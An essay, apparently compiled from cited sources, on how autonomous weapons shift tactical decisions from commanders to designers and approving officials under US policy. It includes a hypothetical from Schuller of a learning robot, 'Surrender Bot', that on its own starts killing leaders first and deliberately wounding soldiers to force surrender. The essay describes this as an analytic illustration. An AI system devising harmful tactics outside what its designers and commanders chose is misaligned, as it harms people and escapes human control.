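# Military command when autonomous systems make tactical decisions

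## What commanders decide and what an autonomous weapon takes over

Military command is the lawful authority to direct forces and the responsibility for what they do. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. When an officer launches one, its software makes decisions that soldiers would otherwise make during the fight, such as which vehicle to hit and when. People still shape those decisions beforehand. Engineers do so when they build and train the system, officials when they test and approve it, and the commander in the orders for the mission. The range of lawful choices that remain for the commander is called command discretion. It matters legally as well as tactically because the commander is responsible for the result.

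About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, according to Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on them and was interviewed in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Many of these systems follow fixed rules. Some newer designs use image-recognition software and search an area for targets that nobody has seen yet, which leaves less of the battle for the commander to decide.

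### Command, control and the commander's intent

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines command as the legal authority that an officer holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. This authority belongs to a person, never to a headquarters, and makes that person responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. For example, an officer exercises command by ordering an attack, and control by using reports, timings and lines on the map to keep the platoons from firing on one another.

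An earlier manual, the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), paired "the art of command" with "the science of control". In 2019 the Army stopped formally defining either phrase but kept the contrast. The art of command is the skilled and creative use of authority through timely decisions and leadership. It shows most clearly when a commander must choose between acting now on poor information and acting later on better information. Control is closer to a science because staffs can measure and calculate much of it, including movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons. The two overlap, since deciding how tightly to control a subordinate is part of the art of command. The Army also holds that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform". This is a premise of its doctrine, and weapons that select their own targets call it somewhat into question.

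Mission command is the Army's preferred way of exercising this authority, though officers have differed over how far to apply it. Superiors state the purpose of a mission and leave subordinates to choose how to achieve it. The idea goes back to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. Its rationale is that nobody at headquarters knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle, and that the subordinate on the spot often sees more.

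The commander's intent links these separate decisions by stating the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Commanders write it themselves, and it should be no longer than a brief paragraph. Subordinates rely on it when the plan fails. The Army's manual uses Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman as a model. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. He left the method to Sherman and asked only to see the plan.

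Under this doctrine, commanders delegate authority based on their judgement of a subordinate's ability and experience, but they remain responsible whatever happens. The subordinate answers to them for how that authority is used. In his Cipher Brief column *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, Joey Gagnard argues that a commander can likewise delegate control to an autonomous system while keeping command. Where no civilians are present, the order might simply be to identify and destroy targets in a defined area.

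That order looks like a mission order, but a mission order also relies on a subordinate who understands its purpose and answers for how he carries it out. Suppose a commander wants enemy vehicles destroyed because they threaten a bridge, and the bridge collapses ten minutes into the attack. A lieutenant who knows the purpose can call off the attack, and will have to explain himself if he doesn't. A munition that carries only a boundary and a list of target features has no information about that purpose, and no superior can hold it to account. Gagnard is right that the commander keeps the responsibility, but "delegation" overstates what the commander does, which in some ways resembles choosing a weapon and accepting how it behaves.

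### The decisions in one engagement

In an invented example, a company commander with about a hundred soldiers learns that enemy armoured vehicles are moving through an area 10 km long and 5 km wide. The commander sends loitering munitions, which are armed drones that stay over an area until they find something to attack. They are set to strike armoured vehicles inside the area for 40 minutes, and no person chooses the individual vehicles.

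Six tactical decisions go into such an attack:

- whether to attack at all
- which targets to strike
- when to strike them
- with what weapon
- at what risk to civilians
- when to stop

A company whose gunners watched the enemy through their sights would make all six decisions during the fight, and could revise most of them until the last seconds. Autonomous weapons differ in how many of these decisions they take over.

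The pilot who fires a radar-homing missile makes nearly every decision, and the missile only has to find the target again. In Horowitz's account, a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a lawful target launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. But no one supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz adds that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school or a hospital.

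The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and fires at them automatically. A person decides that the ship will defend itself this way, and the software then selects which missile to shoot at and when. The operator can still switch it off.

Horowitz's example of a newer weapon, a loitering munition, comes closest to the company commander's box. The munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise, say, a Russian tank. It keeps checking images until it finds a tank, which it then destroys. The features the classifier uses to identify a valid target make up the target profile. So the commander decides to attack armoured vehicles in general, and the munition determines that a particular object, at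 a particular moment, is one of them.

Many loitering munitions leave that last step to a person. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. The Altius drones of the US firm Anduril can recognise and track targets on their own, but their operators reportedly still decide whether to engage or abort. Two drones with similar abilities can therefore leave a commander with quite different amounts of discretion, depending on the operating mode a force chooses.

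A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action but does not fire weapons. A person makes the formal decision. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, a Pentagon official says that the department's AI is of this kind and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. All six decisions do formally stay with the commander, but software that reduces thousands of sensor reports to a short list has discarded most of the alternatives before the commander sees the list.

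In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that directs drones, whenever it can select and engage targets without a human operator. In their view, that software makes the lethal decision and the drone only carries it out.

Side by side, the four systems divide the decisions like this:

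| Decision | Radar-homing missile | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Tank-seeking loitering munition | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack | Pilot | Operator, by switching the mode on | Commander for the mission, munition for each vehicle | Commander |
| Which target | Pilot; the seeker finds it again | Gun | Munition, within its target profile | Software proposes, commander chooses |
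| When | Pilot, at launch | Gun | Munition, within the time limit | Commander |
| With what weapon | Pilot | Operator | Commander | Software may propose, commander chooses |
| At what risk to civilians | Pilot, on the facts at launch | Operator, at switch-on | Commander, as a forecast for the whole box and period | Commander, partly on the software's information |
| When to stop | Nobody after launch | Operator | Preset limits; an operator only if the link and the design allow it | Commander |

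With all three weapons, as Horowitz describes them, a person rather than the weapon weighs harm to civilians against military gain, but the length of time that the person's estimate must hold differs. For the missile, it must hold for one flight to one place, while the company commander's estimate must cover 50 square kilometres for 40 minutes. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h crosses the long side of that area in 20 minutes, so the traffic inside could be completely replaced twice before the mission ends, and the commander has to forecast the risk to people who may not have arrived yet.

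### In, on and out of the loop

The official U.S. terms come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the Pentagon develops and approves these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system, as quoted at the start, and two related types. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

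Scholars and journalists more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly matches the first to the semi-autonomous class and the second to the operator-supervised class.

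The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. A radar-homing missile is as impossible to recall after launch as any autonomous weapon, but the U.S. Department of Defense counts such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures before launch that make it likely the seeker will find only the target they selected.

The company commander's munitions are operating as autonomous weapons because "armoured vehicles in the box" is a class of targets, not a specific target group. The Pentagon's definition of a specific target group covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank. The directive states this exclusion explicitly, although Just Security treats it as something the directive's examples only suggest.

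Just Security raises the harder problem of a target group that disperses before the weapons reach it. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether anybody has selected those targets. The company commander could face the same problem after naming a single column of vehicles in the order. If the enemy drivers dispersed, munitions launched as semi-autonomous weapons might become autonomous ones without any change to their software.

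### What forces field in late 2026

According to CSIS, one strike by a first-person-view drone in Ukraine still takes three to six people. A pilot steers the drone through its camera, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to engage. CSIS also reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, so having a human in the loop is still normal in that war.

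Drones have become autonomous mainly in the last part of the flight, where jamming cuts the radio link. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can fly the last kilometre and hit the target without an operator. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and detonate on impact without a command.

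It is less clear whether anyone has gone further. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself. In the next sentence they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous, and later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These claims are compatible only if "fully autonomous" and "true end-to-end autonomy" mean different things. The paper describes end-to-end autonomy as a machine's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets. A V2U could meet that definition without having end-to-end autonomy, although Bondar and Mande do not draw this distinction.

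Public evidence on the V2U drone is thin. Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025, attributes the label "autonomous" to Ukrainian intelligence and says the drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator control. That describes a capability, and neither account identifies a strike in which a V2U picked its own target. The evidence is similarly weak in the best-known earlier case. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had acted autonomously in Libya, where they attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that reading.

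Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct official statement that it had not. Defensive ones, such as the Phalanx gun, have been at sea for decades. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true only if "AI" excludes the rule-based software in such guns.

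Official plans point towards more autonomy. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not published, describes humans as initiating actions in current practice. According to NDTV, it also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor, and allows that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Budgets and organisational changes also indicate this intent, though they do not show that any new weapon is in service. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with $225 million, had a budget request of roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later, *Internal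 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the new command.

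## How design choices settle tactical questions before a battle

The company commander in the example chooses the box, the 40 minutes and the type of target. The munition's designers settled nearly everything else months or years earlier. "Designers" here means everyone in industry or government who specifies, builds, trains or tests the munition. Seven of their choices replace judgements that soldiers would otherwise make while looking at the enemy.

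| Design choice | Battlefield judgement it replaces |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Whether an object is the kind of thing the commander wants destroyed |
| Training data | Whether it resembles enemy vehicles that the soldier has learned to recognise |
| Confidence threshold | How sure is sure enough to fire |
| Ranking of targets | Which target to hit first |
| Treatment of doubt | What to do when the object may be something else |
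| Abort conditions | When to call off an attack that has begun |
| Behaviour when the link fails | What to do when cut off from headquarters |

### What counts as enemy armour

A target profile must describe enemy armour by features a sensor can measure, such as shape, heat and movement. But under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on targeting, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A camera can identify a tank well enough, but it is much worse at detecting how the tank is being used. A gunner might notice that the crew has climbed out with their hands up, or that a tracked vehicle with the hull of a troop carrier is an ambulance. The munition responds to such signs only if somebody included them in the profile and the sensor can detect them. If both armies drive the same model of tank, the designer must find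 a visible difference between them or rely on the commander to keep friendly tanks out of the area where the munition searches for targets.

In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), Alan Schuller, a Marine Corps officer at the U.S. Naval War College, traces the difficulty to the kind of goal an AI system can pursue. He argues that for the foreseeable future people will have to express such goals in numbers. "Do not kill more than five civilians" qualifies if the machine can tell who is a civilian, but designers can only approximate "Do the right thing" with measurable substitutes, such as target profiles. Schuller expects substitutes to work fairly well for an unmanned submarine that hunts other submarines, because signals, sounds and manoeuvres identify its targets and few civilians travel at that depth. He thinks 2019 technology is unsuited to telling fighters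 from nearby civilians in a city. Targeting armoured vehicles on a road is probably between the two in difficulty.

A classifier learns its target profile from training images rather than a written description, so the people who collect and label those images partly decide what counts as a tank. If they used intact tanks photographed in summer, the classifier may do badly with a tank under netting in the snow. A gunner would recognise that the sight was unfamiliar and could say so, whereas an ordinary classifier produces a score whether or not the image resembles its training data. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis in law, therefore treats data as a key point for building in compliance with the law of war, well before deployment.

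Scharre's (2018) briefing slides, *Autonomous Weapons*, describe machine intelligence as brittle. It is often better than people at narrow tasks but can fail dramatically outside the conditions its designers intended. He also warns that the same failure can recur across many systems. If twelve gunners judge separately, some will judge poorly, but twelve copies of one munition share the same training, so a gap in the training data affects the whole attack.

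### How sure is sure enough

The classifier scores each image, and the munition attacks only if the score exceeds a threshold. The software in Schuller's submarine likewise combines the signals, sounds and manoeuvres it detects into a percentage of certainty that the object is an enemy submarine, and attacks if the percentage is above a cutoff that people have chosen. Soldiers already know a rough equivalent in the weapons control status, an order (hold, tight or free) that sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. A superior can change that order during the battle, but a threshold stays where the designer set it unless the design lets someone adjust it.

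A lower threshold finds more of the enemy and also accepts more of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy armour and 980 are lorries, tractors and cars. At a loose threshold the classifier detects 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others. At a strict threshold the figures are 70 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If the classifier looks at every vehicle once, the loose threshold accepts 0.90 × 20 = 18 enemy vehicles and 0.01 × 980 = 9.8 others, so about 65 per cent of the accepted targets are correct. The results change when only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles are enemy armour:

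| Threshold | Enemy vehicles in the box | Enemy vehicles accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| Strict | 20 | 14 | about 1 | 93% |
| Loose | 5 | 4.5 | about 10 | 31% |
| Strict | 5 | 3.5 | about 1 | 78% |

The figures are averages, which is why half a vehicle can appear. A simple product explains the pattern:

correct targets per wrong one = (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × (enemy vehicles ÷ other vehicles)

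The designer sets the first bracket, which is 90 for the loose threshold and 700 for the strict one. The commander sets the second by choosing the place, and it is 1 to 49 in the box with 20 enemy vehicles and 1 to 199 in the box with five. With the loose threshold, the system accepts 90 ÷ 49, or about 1.8, correct targets for every wrong one in the first box, but fewer than one correct target for every two wrong ones in the second. Below about 11 enemy vehicles in a thousand, most of the targets it accepts at this threshold are wrong.

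The choice between the thresholds is also a judgement about how much harm destroying a tank justifies. With 20 enemy vehicles in the box, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one destroys four more tanks but also hits roughly nine more wrong targets, a little over two for each extra tank. With five enemy vehicles, it destroys only one more tank for the same nine wrong targets. Some wrong targets will be wrecks or empty lorries rather than cars carrying civilians, but the law still requires commanders to judge, for each attack, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A designer who fixes the loose threshold at the factory accepts both trade-offs without knowing which one a commander will face.

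The length of the search matters as well as its location. If the 20 enemy vehicles stay put while the other traffic in the box is completely replaced twice, the munitions pass over 2,940 other vehicles instead of 980. About 29 of these meet the loose threshold, and the share of correct targets falls from 65 to 38 per cent.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones overlook how militaries develop and deploy these weapons. The figures support this argument to some extent. The same software is right 65 per cent of the time in one area and 31 per cent in another, so its reliability always depends partly on where it is used. But a commander can judge that reliability only with the designers' error rates, an estimate of how many enemy vehicles are in the area, and some reason to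 think that rates measured on a test range still hold there.

### Which first, what if, and when to stop

Suppose the commander has ten munitions and the loose threshold has accepted 28 targets. If the munitions attack targets in the order they find them, they will hit, on average, six or seven enemy vehicles and three or four others. The designer could instead rank the targets by confidence, which would probably reduce the errors but would also favour a tank in the open over a camouflaged one beside the bridge. A ranking by type might put air-defence vehicles ahead of tanks. A platoon leader who distributes fire among targets makes the same choice for a particular purpose, and can reverse it when the enemy moves.

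Designers sometimes build a system that learns to rank targets instead of writing the ranking themselves. Schuller imagines a robot called Surrender Bot, which clears buildings with a laser and learns how to use it most effectively to make the enemy surrender. When the robot detects a leader, it generally kills that person first. In his account, nobody programmed that priority, and the robot's operators do not know beforehand whom it will target.

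The designer also decides whether the munition, when the score is too low, ignores the object, circles for another look or sends the image to an operator. More looks can help or hurt, depending on how the designer combines the results. If one acceptance in ten looks is enough to trigger an attack, and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per look becomes nearly 10 per cent per vehicle, or about 94 of the 980 other vehicles. Requiring three looks in a row to agree makes the rate much lower. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a tarpaulin that resembles a turret resembles one on every look.

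Soldiers in doubt also have more options than a munition does. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recounts a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knew whether there were civilians inside. The Americans could destroy the building, approach it and aim directly at the fighters, or withdraw. A loitering munition over the same building can only strike or hold off, since its designers gave it no means of going inside. Schuller adds that a machine that defaults to doing nothing when unsure is more predictable and less likely to survive.

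Abort conditions specify in advance when an attack must stop, a decision someone would otherwise make on the spot. Schuller's submarine, for example, has hard rules that stop an attack if the target is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. Such rules work when the designer has foreseen the circumstance and a sensor can detect it, but no designer is likely to have foreseen the collapsed bridge in the earlier example. More generally, Schuller argues that people must assume the machine may do anything the hard rules do not forbid, however strange it would seem to a soldier.

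The last choice concerns jamming. CSIS reports that most of today's unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. A designer can improve on this by programming the munition to return, circle until the link comes back, destroy itself harmlessly or carry on with the attack. Scharre describes the broader choice as one between "fail-safe" and "fail-deadly" systems. A lieutenant who lost contact would go on serving the commander's intent, but a munition follows its programmed response. If it carries on, the enemy can choose when human supervision ends by jamming the link. If it always aborts, the enemy can defeat the whole attack with a jammer. A commander might well want it to carry on over an empty plain but abort near a town. Some designs let commanders choose the response before launch, but others do not.

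### Corn's argument that control moves to procurement

Geoffrey Corn's chapter *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), about "taking the man out of the loop", gives the best-developed argument that authority moves to these earlier stages. Corn begins by describing soldiers as autonomous weapon systems too, since they reason for themselves in battle and no army can guarantee that they will do so lawfully. Armies send them anyway because a commander continues to influence them long after basic training, by training the unit further, setting its standards and disciplining those who break them.

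An officer has no such influence over a weapon's software. Corn likens the weapon to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat, though the soldier, unlike the weapon, starts to absorb the unit's habits on arrival. The officer who launches the weapon must therefore take its judgement largely on faith. Corn argues that development and procurement are thus the decisive stage for keeping a truly autonomous weapon's attacks lawful. With most weapons, the user's decisions about when, where and how to fire do more to ensure this than legal review before fielding.

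Corn argues that the command requesting the weapon should state its task and purpose precisely, for instance to find and suppress enemy air defences, so that lawyers can judge it for that use. He also thinks the state should require more confidence that the weapon will act lawfully than it requires for a new soldier, partly because a field commander cannot correct the weapon later and partly because engineers can inspect software more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a mind. The second reason looks weaker for neural networks, since Schuller notes that even their programmers sometimes do not understand their behaviour. Because control shifts to the officials who approve the weapon, Corn wants criminal liability to shift to them too.

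His thesis that "authority shifts" covers only compliance with the law of war, not every tactical choice, and only weapons that imitate human reasoning. In 2016 he did not expect militaries to be able to buy such weapons in the foreseeable future.

His examples of existing weapons partly support the opposite conclusion. The Phalanx gun cannot tell a civilian from an enemy, or friend from foe. It causes little concern, he explains, because a fast, low-flying missile approaching a warship is almost certainly an attack. An anti-personnel mine cannot make these distinctions either, and many states have banned it because civilians and friendly soldiers may walk where it lies. The two weapons therefore differ mainly in where they are used. In the calculation above, location determines the mix of enemy and other vehicles, and the commander controls where the weapon is used. *Command Responsibility*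 (2021) similarly calls for commanders at least to limit the time and space in which such a weapon operates, and to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

For munitions like the company commander's, control has moved only partly, but it would move further as the software improved. If the ratio of detections to false alarms were 100,000 instead of 90 or 700, more than 99 per cent of accepted targets would be correct in either box, and the choice between the boxes would hardly affect that share. Corn's thesis is therefore most plausible for the most capable weapons, which are the ones he meant it for. Even with a perfect tank detector, though, the commander would still have to decide whether destroying tanks there served any purpose.

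Schuller's legal argument also leads back to the design stage. He divides what people give a weapon into capabilities, such as its vehicle, sensors and endurance, and authorities, meaning the programs that govern it. He argues that the law forbids any combination so extensive that people cannot reasonably predict whether they can use the weapon lawfully. Just Security's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, an essay about research at the same Naval War College centre, adds that the law does not require a person to act close to the moment of the attack, as long as people could reasonably foresee which targets, or which class of targets, the weapon would hit. A field commander can seldom make that prediction alone and has to rely on what the designers built and tested.

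Soldiers can still influence the design of military software. According to CSIS, Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as front-line units asked for more. But Delta coordinates drones and intelligence, so its history is not evidence that soldiers set the thresholds of a weapon.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more formal way for decision-makers to take part. They would sign an "advance control directive" authorising a system's future actions, after working with it extensively in development, simulation, exercises and trials. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. A simulation could slow down a cyber defence that reacts in an instant, or speed up a long undersea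 patrol, so that a person could follow each decision. Devitt offers this as a method to develop and does not specify legal requirements. It would probably work better for a senior command with months to prepare than for a company commander who receives the munitions the week before an attack.

### Mines, torpedoes and contextual judgement

An obvious objection to this thesis is that weapons have always embodied design choices. Corn himself calls the anti-personnel mine "quintessentially autonomous". The engineer who sets the pressure needed to detonate a mine decides, perhaps years before anyone passes over it, whether a child's weight is enough or only a lorry's. The maker of a homing missile likewise chooses which signals its seeker will follow. Just Security makes the related point that anti-tank mines are not unlawful merely because they can lie in place for a long time. On this view,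 a tank classifier is a more elaborate fuse, and commanders have always used fuses that somebody else designed.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that designers now build a different kind of judgement into weapons. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data, from autonomous systems, which interpret unstructured surroundings and make decisions under uncertainty. A mine's pressure plate registers a lorry's weight but does not judge whether the lorry is military. The soldiers who laid the mine made any such judgement when they chose the road. With the tank-seeking munition, part of the judgement that a particular object is hostile has moved into the software.

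Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum between these cases. A guided torpedo that hits the ship it was fired at carries out a decision people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature works from a less exact description of its target. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat works from the loosest description, since whether a ship is a threat depends on what it is doing and why. They concede that no clear boundary divides the spectrum, and that experts have to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

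The reply is largely right about the armed vessel but only half right about the company commander's munition. A tank classifier contains a judgement about what counts as a tank but very little about circumstances. It cannot take into account that the enemy has asked for a truce or that the tanks are withdrawing. The designers did not take over those judgements. Commanders can try to anticipate such circumstances when they plan, but during the flight no one may be judging them. Some of the authority a commander loses therefore goes unexercised instead of passing to someone else.

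Van Diggelen and colleagues explain why earlier decisions cannot fully replace later ones. The earlier people exercise control, the more time they have to deliberate but the less they know about the context of the event, so designers have the most time and know the least about the context.

### Whether a designer decides

The designer of the loose threshold knew nothing about this valley, and possibly nothing about this war, so it seems strange to say that the designer decided to destroy a particular lorry. Schuller insists that the machine did not decide either. He argues that an AI system no more values its goals than a sewing machine values the clothes it helps to make, though he grants that the goals may reflect the programmers' value judgements. That would leave the commander, who launched the attack and is easy to identify, as the one who decided.

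But the commander did not know about the lorry either. The order was to strike armoured vehicles in the box, and the munition found the lorry later. If not knowing about the lorry means that the designer did not decide to hit it, then the commander did not decide to hit it either. The designer adopted a general rule that the munition should strike anything that scores above the threshold, and the commander chose to apply that rule in a known place, on a known evening, for a reason. Both decisions, along with the driver's choice of road, led to the lorry's destruction.

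Van Diggelen and colleagues reject the search for a single decision-maker. They cite an analysis that divides the chain of decisions into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. This describes quite accurately how military organisations work, but it could also allow everyone in the chain to blame someone else. Filler (2026), however, argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that humanitarian law does not require a weapon to have intentions but does require commanders to foresee its effects reasonably well. If they cannot reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, they must not use it there, and a chain of command that authorises its use anyway remains morally culpable.

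So a designer sets a policy for cases the designer will never see. This gives designers considerable influence but not command, because they cannot order anyone into battle. The commander has the same legal authority to direct the attack as before, but less discretion in how to carry it out. For example, a commander who would have chosen the strict threshold for a valley full of refugees may find that the launcher has only the loose one.

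It is harder to say that designers set a weapon's policy when the weapon keeps learning after its release. Schuller's Surrender Bot trains in a laboratory and continues to learn in combat. It sometimes deliberately wounds a soldier so that the screaming will persuade the others to give up. Its designers chose surrender as the goal and barred attacks on anyone already wounded or surrendering, but neither they nor the commander who sent the robot into the building chose this tactic.

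## How approval rules decide what commanders may use

In the U.S. military, the company commander could not use those munitions until senior officials in Washington had approved them. Their approval also limits which missions any commander may use them for. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

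The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any of them. It sets conditions for their design, requires senior approval of some weapons at two points, and gives duties to the commanders who use them. Horowitz (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many Pentagon officials misread the first version as a ban, while advocacy groups suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots.

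### What the design must allow

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the document never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, says the drafters left that phrase out on purpose. They meant human judgement to be an informed decision by a person before anyone uses force. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used where there are no communications. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but he thinks the two earlier decisions are enough.

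The rule on time and place is more specific and requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) mentioned only the period, and the 2023 revision added the area. The rule protects the company commander's most important choices, the box and the 40 minutes.

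No rule gives the commander control of the confidence threshold or the ranking of targets. Reviewers must check that the target-selection logic and the planned use of the weapon together account for risks to anything that is not a target. If a munition has only a loose threshold, they could reject it because of those risks, or they could approve it for places with little civilian traffic. If they approved it, the commander would have to judge whether the valley is such a place.

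### Who signs, and what commanders lose

The first senior review comes after research, prototypes and early experiments, and before formal development. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate that earlier work. Three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. They look mainly at designs and plans. For example, they verify that the design allows for human judgement, that testers have a realistic plan, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

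The second review comes before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman sign again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research chief. By then the developers must have demonstrated that trained people can use the weapon with appropriate judgement, that it performs under realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have finished the full legal review.

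At each review the three officials share one checklist, so the division of concerns in this table is inferred from the offices they hold.

| Who signs | What the signature settles | What it leaves to the field commander |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy, at both reviews | The kinds of mission, target and setting the department accepts | Whether to use the weapon on a particular mission of that kind |
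| Under secretary for research and engineering, before development | Whether the design can keep to limits of time and area | Where to set those limits |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, before fielding | Whether the test results are good enough to issue the weapon | Whether local conditions resemble the tests |
| Vice chairman, at both reviews | Whether the weapon suits the armed forces as a whole | Tactics |

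Field commanders do not sign the approvals. The combatant commanders, who direct U.S. operations in a region or a specialised field, can put forward their needs through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A working group drawn from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff advises the signatories. The combatant commands have no seat of their own, so the vice chairman comes closest to representing the people who will use the weapon.

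After a weapon is fielded, combatant commanders must use it in a manner consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If officials approved the company commander's munition for use against armoured columns in open country, a commander could not simply load a new target profile to attack lorries in a town. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its targets or surroundings differ substantially from the approved ones.

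These reviews went unused for years, though. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In August 2023, a defence official said the process had started but would not name a weapon. Before then, the services may have built only exempt weapons, or they may have avoided projects they wrongly thought were forbidden. Horowitz gives some support to the second explanation, arguing that myths about the directive created "imaginary — and then real — barriers". A rule that is misunderstood in this way can limit commanders' choices even if no one applies it.

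Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Arms Control Association thought it was meant to make development easier by clarifying the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. These judgements are compatible because the directive sets out how to get permission. Making it clearer helps developers but disappoints anyone who wanted a ban.

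### Exemptions and the emergency waiver

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review, although they still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, an exemption added in 2023
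- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Except for the semi-autonomous class, these exemptions cover attacks on objects only, never on people. Mines and cyber weapons are outside the directive altogether.

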